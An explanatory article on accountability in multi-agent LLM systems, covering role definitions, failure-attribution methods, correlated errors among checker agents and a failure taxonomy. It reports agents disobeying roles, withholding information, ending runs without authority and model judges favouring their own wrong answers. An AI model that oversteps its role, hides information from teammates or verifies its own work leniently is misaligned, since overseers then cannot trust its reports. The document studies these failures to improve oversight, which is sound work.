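# General-purpose agent roles and the loss of accountability in multi-agent LLM systems

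## What are agents, roles, messages and coordinators?

A multi-agent LLM system is a computer program in which two or more agents work on the same task and exchange messages or share stored information. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model used in chatbots. Developers have built such systems to write software, research companies, browse the web and look for new drugs. When a system produces bad work, its owners usually want to know which agent went wrong, at which step, and whether any agent was responsible for catching the mistake. This is often hard to determine, especially when all the agents have similar, broad instructions. Engineers have proposed three remedies: strict definitions of each agent's role, messages with a fixed structure, and a single coordinator that does the high-level reasoning.

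### Agents, messages and traces

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A *harness* makes it an agent, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The harness is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompt, runs the tools the model calls and keeps track of what has happened so far.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the resulting loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Suppose the task is to write a short report on a company's merger. The agent's initial history, $h_0$, contains only the task. The model reads the history and picks an action, $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$, such as a news search. The environment $E$ (here, the search engine) returns an observation, $o_t = E(\alpha_t)$. The harness appends the action and observation to the history, and the model reads the longer history and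 picks its next action, perhaps opening the company's filings. If the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness cuts some of it.

So saying that an agent "sees" something means only that the text is in its history, and saying that it "decides" something means only that the model's output determines what the program does next.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its prompt, its conversation so far and its ability to act, for instance through tools. Under this definition, one model can serve many agents. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, every agent ran on ChatGPT-3.5 (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Each agent had a different system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else, which made one a programmer and another a reviewer.

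A *message* is output from one agent that enters another agent's history. A single agent has everything it did in one history, but a team has no common memory unless someone builds one, so its members must share what they know through messages. Kim and colleagues point out that compressing this knowledge into messages loses information.

The loss is easiest to see at a *handoff*, where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. ChatDev splits a project into design, coding and testing, and gives each subtask to a pair of agents, one that instructs and one that carries out the instructions. The pair talks for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if the second agent marks its reply as an agreed solution. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, so the tester receives the code without the argument for writing it that way. Qian and colleagues left out the conversation intentionally, since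 too much text can overwhelm the later agents.

The *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs in one run, and anyone who investigates a failure starts there. Traces are long, and the roughly 150 that Cemri and colleagues had experts read averaged over 15,000 lines each. A trace also contains only what the harness records. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that modify themselves, each agent's log begins with the complete prompt it started from, so that a replay includes it. Without that entry, a reader could see what an agent did but not what it was instructed to do.

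### The coordinator and the five arrangements

A *coordinator* is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and decides when to stop. Many sources call it an "orchestrator", and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same job as that of a leader, which sets the overall goals and monitors the other agents. *Workers* are the agents that carry out the assigned parts. Not every system has a coordinator. Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements that differ in who can message whom and who directs the work.

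A single agent keeps everything in one history. It decides each step as it searches the news, reads the filings and writes the merger report. It is still one agent if it also criticises its own draft, because one loop does all the reasoning.

Independent agents would each attempt the merger report without seeing one another's work. A final component, the aggregator, then merges their outputs. In the three-agent version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator only joined the texts together, without comparing them or taking a vote. If one agent gives the purchase price as $2 billion and another as $3 billion, both figures can reach the reader.

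A coordinator with three workers might assign one the news, another the filings and the third the effect on the company's debt. It reads what they send back, then either assigns more work or stops. Each worker sees only its own part and the coordinator's messages. The coordinator sees every worker's findings, but not necessarily the searches behind them. Its power depends on the designer, who must decide how it combines the results, whether it may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what counts as finished. In the experiments, the coordinator had at most five rounds.

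Peers who all talk to each other have no such centre. In the same experiments, three agents debated for three rounds, each with its own record of the debate, and settled the answer by consensus. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. Among peers the two are hard to separate, because a message that reports a finding may also steer what the others do next.

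The fifth arrangement is a coordinator with some peer links. The worker on debt can ask the worker on filings for a figure directly. The coordinator keeps its authority, but a worker may now act on something the coordinator never sent, so anyone reconstructing the run also needs the messages between workers.

The best of these arrangements depends heavily on the task. In the experiments, results ranged from an 80.8% gain over a single agent to a 70.0% loss. Real systems also mix or stretch the five types. ChatDev, for example, is a chain of two-agent conversations and doesn't fit neatly into any of them. An arrangement determines which agents communicate and which have authority, but not how the work is divided. Three workers under a coordinator can have different briefs or all have the same one.

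### Three meanings of "role"

A role is the part of the work that belongs to one agent, but the literature uses the word for at least three different things. A system can have any one of them without the others.

Often it means a persona, a sentence in the prompt such as "you are a senior analyst". Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that designers should put role definitions into practice through persona descriptions. Their argument is conceptual, and its aim is agents whose behaviour makes social sense to people, which is a different aim from tracing faults. Personas do change what a model produces. When Qian and colleagues took the roles out of all the ChatDev prompts, the share of programs that compiled and ran fell from 88% to 58%, and their overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, the largest drop of any component they removed. A programmer with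 the words "prefer GUI design" in its prompt wrote programs with windows and buttons; without them it wrote command-line programs. (The model was GPT-3.5, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.)

However, a persona can leave an agent's duties very broad. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces ChatDev's prompt for its chief executive, whose responsibilities include being an active decision-maker, "leader, manager, and executor". These responsibilities seem to exclude almost nothing in a software project. Although the job title is specific, the instructions come close to a *general-purpose brief*, which lets an agent do any part of the task and gives it no duty that belongs to it alone.

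The second meaning of "role" is a division of labour. *MAC-AMP* (2026), a multi-agent system for designing antimicrobial peptides, separates the two meanings within each agent's profile. The profile lists the agent's title, expertise and goal, and has a separate entry headed "Role" that sets out where the agent's responsibility ends, what it may decide, and its obligations towards the other positions. The goal must also avoid overlap with other positions.

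Such a charter is still text in a prompt, and a model can depart from it. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) paired an agent that gave instructions with an agent that carried them out. In preliminary trials, the two agents switched places, which the researchers called role flipping. They tried to prevent it by including "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" in the second agent's prompt. Role flipping is an extreme case of *role drift*, in which an agent moves, over the course of a run, into functions that belong to another role.

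In the third sense, a role is a set of permissions that the software enforces whatever the model outputs. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives an exact version. An agent for role $r$ is a function

$$\alpha_r : \mathsf{Slice}(r) \times \Omega \to \mathsf{Action}(r)$$

Here $\mathsf{Slice}(r)$ is the portion of the system's data that role $r$ may access, and $\mathsf{Action}(r)$ is the role's set of actions. $\Omega$ stands for input from outside the formalism, such as the model's reply, a tool's output or a decision that a person types at a terminal. The model may produce any text, but the function can only return an action from the role's own set. The formalism also has no operation that lets one agent read another's slice or receive its proposal.

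Permissions determine what an agent can do, not what it ought to do. A reviewer with permission to block a release may let a bad one through without breaking any access rule. A persona does not grant permissions either. *L3M* separates the two by defining a persona as a set of files that several agents can "wear" and using a separate grant to govern what each agent may do. No grant lets an agent rewrite the shared persona, which only a human's command can change. An agent could therefore have the persona of a careful senior reviewer and permission to edit every file, but no duty to review any particular one.

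### Three parts of accountability

Accountability for a failed run involves three questions: whose act or omission changed the outcome (causal), who had the duty to act otherwise (normative), and which person or organisation answers for the result (human).

A case from ChatDev shows the difference between a normative finding and a causal one. Cemri and colleagues found the chief product officer agent ending a conversation before the chief executive agent had agreed. They classify this as disobeying a role specification, which is a normative finding because the agent made a decision that the specification gave to another agent. Whether the early ending ruined that particular program is a causal question, and answering it would require knowing how the run would have gone had the conversation continued. The researchers changed the workflow to give the chief executive agent the final say, and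 they report that this contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success. This is decent evidence that the fault matters across many runs, but it cannot show what happened in any single run.

A language model cannot refund a customer or lose a professional licence, so if someone must answer for the broken program, it will be a person or a firm. That might be whoever wrote the workflow that let the product officer end the conversation, or whoever sold the program.

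Either the causal or the normative part can be present without the other. In the merger report example, one of the three independent agents gave the wrong purchase price and so caused the error in the final text, but no agent neglected a duty to catch it, because the aggregator had no instruction to compare anything. An agent can also fail in its duty without causing harm, as when a reviewer skips its review of a correct program.

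Duties can also overlap so much that nobody can say which agent is responsible for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common agent roles, including a reviewer for "quality assessment, critique", a critic for "adversarial evaluation" and a tester that writes and runs tests. The list is a sensible catalogue of capabilities, but if a team has all three roles and a bug gets through, the descriptions do not settle which agent should have stopped it.

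### From simulated companies to general-purpose teams

The systems that set the pattern appeared in 2023. In CAMEL, released in March, a person supplied an idea, such as a trading bot, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A third agent made the idea more specific, then the trader agent gave the programmer agent instructions until the trader agent declared the task done. Li and colleagues reported that both human judges and GPT-4 preferred the results to what gpt-3.5-turbo produced in one attempt. ChatDev followed in July, with agents acting as chief executive, technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. *MetaGPT* (2023) appeared in August. It was modelled on the standard operating procedures of human firms, and its product manager, architect and engineer agents passed documents from one to the next. All three systems borrowed their division of labour from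 human workplaces, but it is uncertain how much this contributed to their success. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when a team of agents beats a single model, the cause may be the collaboration, the prompt-writing that went into the roles, or the extra computation that several agents use.

Later systems loosened the fixed company structure. AutoGen, a programming framework, had developers define the agents and the conversation pattern for each application. By 2025, Cemri and colleagues were collecting traces from both the older software-company systems and teams such as Magentic-One, which they ran on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents. The roles in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* are mostly functions that any project could need, such as researcher, planner, critic and orchestrator, rather than officers of a firm, as in ChatDev. Such a team can work on a merger report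 one day and a software bug the next, so its designer has to write the agents' instructions without knowing the task.

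## Why do general-purpose briefs make failures hard to trace?

To blame an agent for a failure, an investigator compares what the agent did with what it should have done. A general-purpose brief contains very little about what any one agent should have done, so the comparison is often inconclusive.

Suppose a user asks three agents how fast a company's revenue grew from 2024 to 2025. The true figures are $40 million and $50 million, so revenue grew by 25%. Agent A searches the company's filings, copies the 2023 figure of $32 million by mistake and labels it 2024. It gets the 2025 figure right. Agent B then calculates the growth:

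$$\frac{50-32}{32} = 56.25\%$$

Agent C writes a paragraph with this number in it, and the paragraph goes to the user.

In one version of the team, all three agents are generalists with the same prompt: answer the question, use any tool, help the others. In another, each has a separate duty. A, the retriever, must return the figure for the year requested. B, the calculator, must apply the right formula to the figures it receives. C, the checker, must compare every figure with the filing before writing the answer. Both teams could produce the same trace, but it would be much easier to determine which agent went wrong in the team with separate duties.

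### Two definitions of the error that matters

The most widely used definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who built Who&When, a dataset of failed runs with a responsible agent and step marked in each. They treat a run as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, in which exactly one agent acts at each step. $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace its action $a_t$ with a correct one, leave everything before step $t$ alone, and let the later steps adjust to the correction. If the new run is $\tau^{(i,t)}$, the mistake was a *decisive error* when

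$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

In other words, correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes pass this test, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

All three generalists can fail this way in the same run. If A had found the $40 million figure, B would have calculated 25% and C would have reported it. B could also have opened the filing and replaced the wrong figure before dividing, and C could have done the same before writing. A correction at any of the three steps would have fixed the result, and A gets the blame only because it acted first.

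The tie-break gives a benchmark the one answer it needs per run. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a newer attribution method, argues that the earliest correctable mistake is the most useful place to make a repair. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the same rule, though it acknowledges that several agent-step pairs may qualify. But the rule doesn't show that A's mistake mattered more than B's or C's.

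It is also unclear whether B made a mistake, and under the definition only a mistake can be decisive. B's arithmetic was correct, but it didn't open the filing. For a generalist, that was one of many things it might have done, so an investigator could reasonably decide either way on whether the omission was a mistake. A calculator in B's place would have made no mistake, because its job is to divide the numbers it receives. Doing that again gives 56.25%, so no correction within its role would make the run succeed. The specialist team therefore has two faults, the retriever's wrong figure and the checker's approval of it, and each breaches a duty that belonged to one agent. No generalist breached a duty that was its alone. If their shared prompt includes "be accurate", all three fell short of it equally.

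Zhang and colleagues had human experts label the runs, and their written guidelines show that this took a lot of judgment. If several agents had erred, the experts had to choose the one that made the most serious mistake, even if another mistake came first. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. So the dataset may name an agent even when no single agent was clearly at fault.

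Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their own benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point of no return. Let $\tau_{\leq t}$ be the run up to and including step $t$, and let $\tau'$ be any valid way of continuing it. In the notation above, the failure step is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau_{\leq t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \text{ for every } \tau' \,\}$$

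This is the earliest step after which every continuation fails. The agent that acted at that step is responsible.

The two definitions give different answers for the specialist team. Zhang and colleagues would blame the retriever for returning the wrong figure, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because failure becomes inevitable only when it approves the paragraph. Until then, even after the calculator's step, the run can still succeed because the checker may compare the figure with the filing. Since the agents have separate duties, an investigator can report both that the retriever introduced the error and that the checker missed it.

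The newer definition also has a problem with the generalists, because its formula and its written explanation blame different agents. Read literally, the formula assigns blame to C, the last agent that could have opened the filing. However, Chen and colleagues explain that blame moves to a later agent if that agent is "explicitly responsible" for checking. None of the generalists is, so the blame stays with A. This condition is there for a good reason. A language model's output is partly random, so a later agent might always find the right figure by chance, and hardly any failure would be inevitable before the last step unless the definition considered who is supposed to check.

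Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, shows that even a team with clear roles can lose track of a missed check. He had a planner, an executor and a critic answer multiple-choice questions in turn, and he blamed the earliest stage whose error nobody repaired. If all three answers are wrong, the planner gets the blame. A critic that spoils a correct answer gets a mark against it, but a critic that lets a wrong answer through does not. By this logic the checker in the revenue example has done nothing wrong. (Barrak saved every stage's answer, so anyone could add the missing mark.)

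### When several agents could have prevented the failure

Philosophers and logicians use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for cases where more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates it with two factories on a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute. Both do, and since either could have saved the fish, both are responsible. The wrong revenue figure likewise reached the user only because all three generalist agents let it through.

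The phrase also has a behavioural sense, which *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) separates from the formal one. In this sense, an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to prevent it in a team. One can occur without the other. For example, three generalists might each check as carefully as they would alone, yet an investigator still might not be able to tell which of them was responsible for a failure. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) claims that language models make less effort in groups, as people sometimes do. The comparison with people may be misleading, because an agent that repeats its peers' answer may just be continuing the text in its history.

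A run can also contain two unrelated faults. Suppose that B, besides receiving the wrong figure, divides by the 2025 revenue instead of the 2024 revenue. The team now reports $(50-32)/50 = 36\%$. Correcting only A's figure gives $(50-40)/50 = 20\%$, and correcting only B's formula gives 56.25%. Both results are wrong, so neither mistake looks decisive to an investigator who replays the run and fixes one mistake at a time. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by having the later steps adjust "to ensure correctness", but this adjustment also repairs B's formula and so puts all the blame on A.

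*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 26 of 95 failed runs, a second, causally independent fault also propagated to the failure. When agents have separate duties, an investigator can find both faults without replaying anything. For example, the investigator can see that the retriever returned the wrong year and the calculator used the wrong formula.

### Omissions that break no rule

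No agent in the revenue example reopened the filing. Omissions like this are difficult to find in a trace because they leave no entry. To notice one, an investigator has to know that some agent was supposed to act.

*EAIR*, a catalogue of risks in office workflows run by agents (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), includes the "verification vacuum", in which nobody is responsible for a required check. General-purpose briefs can easily create this problem because they allow every agent to check a figure without requiring any of them to do it.

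Precise roles can leave the same gap, though. Another risk in the catalogue involves customer service agents that can each grant small credits. Suppose each agent may grant up to $50, and the company allows at most $100 per customer. The support, retention and billing agents each grant $40 in turn, so every agent stays within its own limit but the customer gets $120. Cancelling any one of the credits would have kept the total at $80, so if the credits count as mistakes, all three are decisive. The earliest-error rule then assigns the failure to the support agent, even though its $40 was well within the company's limit at the time. No agent had the duty to track the total. Narrow roles make omissions traceable only if someone has checked that the roles together cover every necessary check.

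### Duplicated and overwritten work

Agents with the same brief may also do the same work. Suppose two generalists look up a company's 2024 revenue, one finds $32 million and the other $40 million, and both figures go into the team's shared notes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how such a store can hold contradictory entries, with no principled way for a later agent to choose between them. If a later agent uses the wrong figure, the fault might lie with that agent, with the agent that wrote the figure, or with the agent that found the right one and didn't remove the wrong one.

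Overwriting is worse because it can destroy a correction. If A and B share a spreadsheet, B might open the filing and correct the 2024 figure from $32 million to $40 million. A, which loaded the spreadsheet before that change, might then save its whole copy and restore the $32 million. C would read the file and report the wrong growth rate, even though B had fixed the error.

Database engineers call this a lost update. *Position* (2026), which argues for applying database methods to multi-agent systems, suggests that many failures blamed on poor coordination are of this kind. Model calls are slow, so a file can easily change after an agent reads it and before the agent writes to it. *CoAgent* (2026) adds that the agents may leave a final state that they could not have reached by working one after another, in any order. This is a problem for both definitions of the responsible step, because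 they assume that only one agent acts at a time.

*S-Bus* (2026) tested a simple case in which four agents wrote to the same shared entry at the same time. In all 20 trials, the last write replaced the earlier ones without warning. The test was set up to cause collisions, so it shows that work can be lost silently, but not how often this happens in practice. Giving each entry a single owner would prevent most such losses, but it would also rule out a lot of harmless sharing, such as another agent adding a line to a log file. *CoAgent* points out that most overlaps don't affect anything the agents rely on.

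### Identical agents and facts without authors

Sometimes an investigator has only the final report. If the three generalists run on the same model with the same prompt, the style of the sentence about 2024 is unlikely to show which one wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes planting a different statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which the designer has to do before anything goes wrong. A detector then moves along the finished text and identifies which agent's signal best fits each passage.

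A complete trace makes it easy to identify agent A as the one that failed, but knowing this may not help much. A has the same prompt as every other agent, and in the next run B might do the searching. This makes it hard to learn from many failures together. When Zhang and colleagues counted which agents were at fault across many runs of Magentic-One, their automated methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, even though the methods often misjudged individual runs. The count was informative because the same agent always browsed the web. In a team of generalists, a count for agent A combines failures from whatever tasks A happened to do in each run.

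It can also become hard to tell which agent introduced an error while the run is still going. A puts "2024 revenue: $32 million" into the shared history, B repeats it in the calculation, and C repeats it in a draft. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses the term "provenance collapse" for a stored fact that has no recorded writer, source or time. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly points out that when a message has no source attached, it is hard to tell what an agent inherited from what it added. C may also take B's repetition as confirmation. Ma and colleagues list this as false corroboration, in which several documents that share one source count as independent evidence.

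The longer an error takes to surface, the more agents will have repeated it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of a failure and its visible symptom. In the Who&When logs, misread observations such as A's took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for fabricated facts, although the study had only ten misreadings. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), tracing an error back requires knowing which agent introduced a claim, which agents verified or reused it, and which message carried it. Many logs lack this information. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably identify the agent at fault from the agents' outputs alone.

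Giving agents separate duties helps show which one caused a failure. If only the retriever may introduce figures, a wrong figure must have come from the retriever. This only works if agents keep to their roles, which they don't always do.

### Does overlap catch more errors?

Overlap does have an advantage, because more agents may notice the mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the three generalists independently has a 40% chance of catching the wrong revenue figure. All three miss it with probability $0.6^3$, or 21.6%, while a named checker that is 90% reliable misses it only 10% of the time. But if each generalist has a 60% chance, all three miss it with probability $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, and they do better than the checker. The break-even point is about 54% each. Adding agents would also help, since five generalists with a 40% chance each would all miss the error only 7.8%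 of the time.

Out of 1,000 runs with this error, the better generalists would let 64 bad reports through and the checker would let through 100. Each of the 64 would get past three agents, none of which has a particular duty to catch the error. Catching it is the checker's job, and when the checker fails, its owner can rewrite its prompt, test it or replace it. The generalists are the better choice for someone who only wants fewer bad reports this month, but someone who has to explain each bad report to a customer, or who expects to improve the system steadily, might reasonably accept the extra 36.

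A system may be able to have both a named checker and extra checks by other agents. Suppose C is assigned to check the figure and has a 90% chance of catching the error, while A and B also look it over with a 40% chance each. The probability that all three miss the error is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, or 3.6%, and C still has the duty to check. On this view, a general-purpose brief is a problem because it leaves that duty unassigned, and letting several agents check does no harm.

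### Why the checks are rarely independent

All of these figures assume that agents' misses are independent of one another. Some designers build on this assumption. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that takes a vote among several model calls. Its basic analysis treats their errors as independent because each call uses a different random seed, though it also considers what happens if they are not.

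Running the same model with different seeds can add little independent information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers varied independently around its average answer, but that average was often wrong, so they shared an error. Measured against the truth, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906. By the standard formula, $N$ answers with correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.10.

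Checking has the same weakness. If some errors are harder to spot than others, every copy of a model will tend to miss the hard ones. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the general result. Let $p$ be the probability that one agent misses a particular error. Across errors, the probability that $n$ similar agents all miss is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^n] \geq (\mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

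In the invented example, suppose that each generalist misses half of the possible errors 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each still catches 60% overall, but the probability that all three miss an error is now $(0.7^3 + 0.1^3)/2$, or 17.2%, compared with 6.4% in the simple calculation. The named checker, which misses 10%, again does better than the three generalists.

Beaumaster and Schrater measured how often copies of the same model make the same errors in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Models read a record of the opening rounds and had to infer which of two conventions each player was using. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about 32% of the players for whom there was evidence. Three copies were all wrong 16% of the time, compared with 3.4% if their errors had been independent. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong only 11% of the time, but its three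 copies were all wrong 9% of the time, compared with 0.15% under independence. Three copies of the weaker model were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of the stronger model to only 1.11. Checking company filings is a very different task, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the results show that a more accurate model doesn't guarantee a more useful second opinion from another copy of itself.

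Correlated errors can make a task fail less often or more often, depending on whether one error is enough to cause failure. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails when *either* is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors but only 20% with fully shared ones, because the errors fall on the same runs. If it fails only when *both* are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. A report that needs two correct revenue figures is the first kind of task. A second check is the second kind, so correlated errors make it less effective.

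A shared context probably makes things worse. Once "2024 revenue: $32 million" is in everyone's history, B and C are no longer judging the filing afresh. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues on debates between agents, in which 57–77% of strict conformity replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder pattern among human forecasters. Those who had received the same training shared no extra errors, but pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. (People may not have joined teams at random, so the shared information might not be the whole cause.)

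These problems also affect a named checker, and a 90% success rate may be too high an estimate for one that runs on the same model as the retriever. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. Each judgment took place in a fresh context, so a shared conversation can't explain the difference.

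Using different models should help, though it's uncertain how much. In the Hanabi test, observers drawn from four different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for the three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the four models were less accurate on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. For the revenue report, a sensible checker would run on a model from a different developer and read the filing before reading what A and B had written.

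## How often do unclear roles and poor communication cause failures?

The revenue example shows how unclear duties can make a failure hard to trace, but not how common such failures are. The largest count comes from Cemri and colleagues, who labelled the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Agents disobeying their roles made up only 1.5% of the labels. Three clear-cut communication faults (not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input) made up just under 10%. Taken at face value, these figures make both problems look fairly minor, but they depend a lot on how the researchers counted.

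### How the researchers counted

Cemri and colleagues derived their failure types from traces rather than starting with a list. Six experts read about 150 traces from five systems, with each expert spending over 20 hours, and noted whatever went wrong. They compared notes until they found no new kinds of failure in new traces. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

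Three experts then separately labelled 15 traces, five at a time. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The experts reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but they had helped write the definitions and the sample was small. In a further round on two systems that had not been used to develop the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

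OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full dataset, with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. It agreed with the experts on 94% of judgments, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most failure modes are absent from most runs. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. The labels are accurate enough to show which failures are common, but the counts for rare failures are less reliable because a few mistakes can change them a lot.

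| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
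| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

### What the percentages mean

The 14 figures sum to 100.05%, so they look like shares of all the labels. Cemri and colleagues call them the "prevalence" of each mode in the 1,642 runs, which could also mean the share of runs in which the mode occurred, but the counts in their appendix rule this out. In four sets of 100 of these runs, agents disobeyed their roles in 4, 1, 45 and 12 runs, or 62 in total. If the 1.5% figure for this mode were a share of runs, there would be only about 25 such runs in the whole dataset.

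A failure's share of labels can differ from its share of runs because one run can have many labels. Those 400 runs have 1,887 labels in total, an average of 4.7 per run. Disobeying a role accounts for 3.3% of the labels but occurs in 15.5% of the runs.

Most of those breaches also came from one small open model, CodeLlama-7b, which produced 57 of the 62. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B produced the other five. In a smaller comparison of successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, the labeller found no breaches. It may have missed some, since the experts had seen ChatDev's product officer end conversations that the chief executive was supposed to end.

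The choice of systems affects the totals too. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 (the later name of AutoGen) supplied 83% of the runs, while three of the other systems supplied only 30 each. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the three groups as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, from just over 200 traces, whereas the table has 44.2%, 32.4% and 23.5%. That paper's figures presumably come from an earlier version of the study.

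The 44% attributed to system design is a share of the failures MAST covers, not of all failures. Cemri and colleagues chose to focus on failures that better design, coordination or checking might reduce. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, had to add categories for agents' reasoning errors and for errors that spread from earlier failures. Including these in MAST would reduce the share of every other category.

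Finally, a label means that something went wrong during a run, but the run may still have succeeded. Cemri and colleagues suggest that withholding information is especially harmful because it appears almost exclusively in failed runs. But their percentages fit a sample of 30 runs per system, in which withholding occurred in one failed run of ChatDev and one of MetaGPT. Two failed runs are too few to support the claim.

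### How much misalignment is about communication?

Inter-agent misalignment makes up about a third of the labels, but nearly two thirds of those labels are for an agent drifting off the task or acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without any teammates.

The three communication faults are hard to tell apart. In one run, an agent operating a phone app didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues use this run as an example of withholding information, but it is also a failure to ask for clarification. They doubt that standard message formats alone would prevent such cases, because the agents misjudge what their teammates need to know.

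In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined the traces to see how often this kind of misjudgment was the problem. Of 423 traces labelled as misalignment, 258 came from an AG2 system for maths problems, in which one agent solves the problem and a proxy runs its code. The proxy has no knowledge or intentions for the solver to misjudge, so in 61% of this sample the "misalignment" was closer to a tool-use problem.

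Ishfaq and Melo then examined 242 traces from other systems, mostly MetaGPT. In 39 of them (16%), one agent clearly acted without taking account of what another knew or was doing. For example, a coder wrote a clock time in a scheduling field that accepts only a whole hour, and the tester tested the schedule without first checking the format. The true share may be higher, because Ishfaq and Melo wanted to turn the cases into test questions and kept only those with a clear answer. They set aside another 21 as ambiguous, including all 13 from ChatDev.

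The results also varied widely by model, and a single percentage for "communication failures" hides most of this variation. In MetaGPT, 28 of the 53 GPT-4o traces were clear cases, compared with 4 of 47 for Claude and none of 86 for CodeLlama. Agents running on a very weak model may fail before coordination becomes the main difficulty, but this wouldn't explain the low figure for Claude.

### Why do agents so rarely disobey their roles?

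One explanation is that roles don't matter much. Agents mostly stay within their roles, and runs fail because they repeat themselves, don't notice that they have finished, or check the work badly. Stronger models almost never breach their roles, which fits this explanation.

The other explanation is that a vague role is almost impossible to disobey. Under MAST, an agent breaches its role when it departs from the role's "defined responsibilities and constraints", and a general-purpose brief defines very few. If no agent has the duty to end the run, the labeller will record that the team didn't recognise when to stop. If two agents may both do a step, it may record repetition, and if no agent has to check the result, it may record missing verification. Unclear roles would have caused all three failures, but none would be labelled as disobeying a role.

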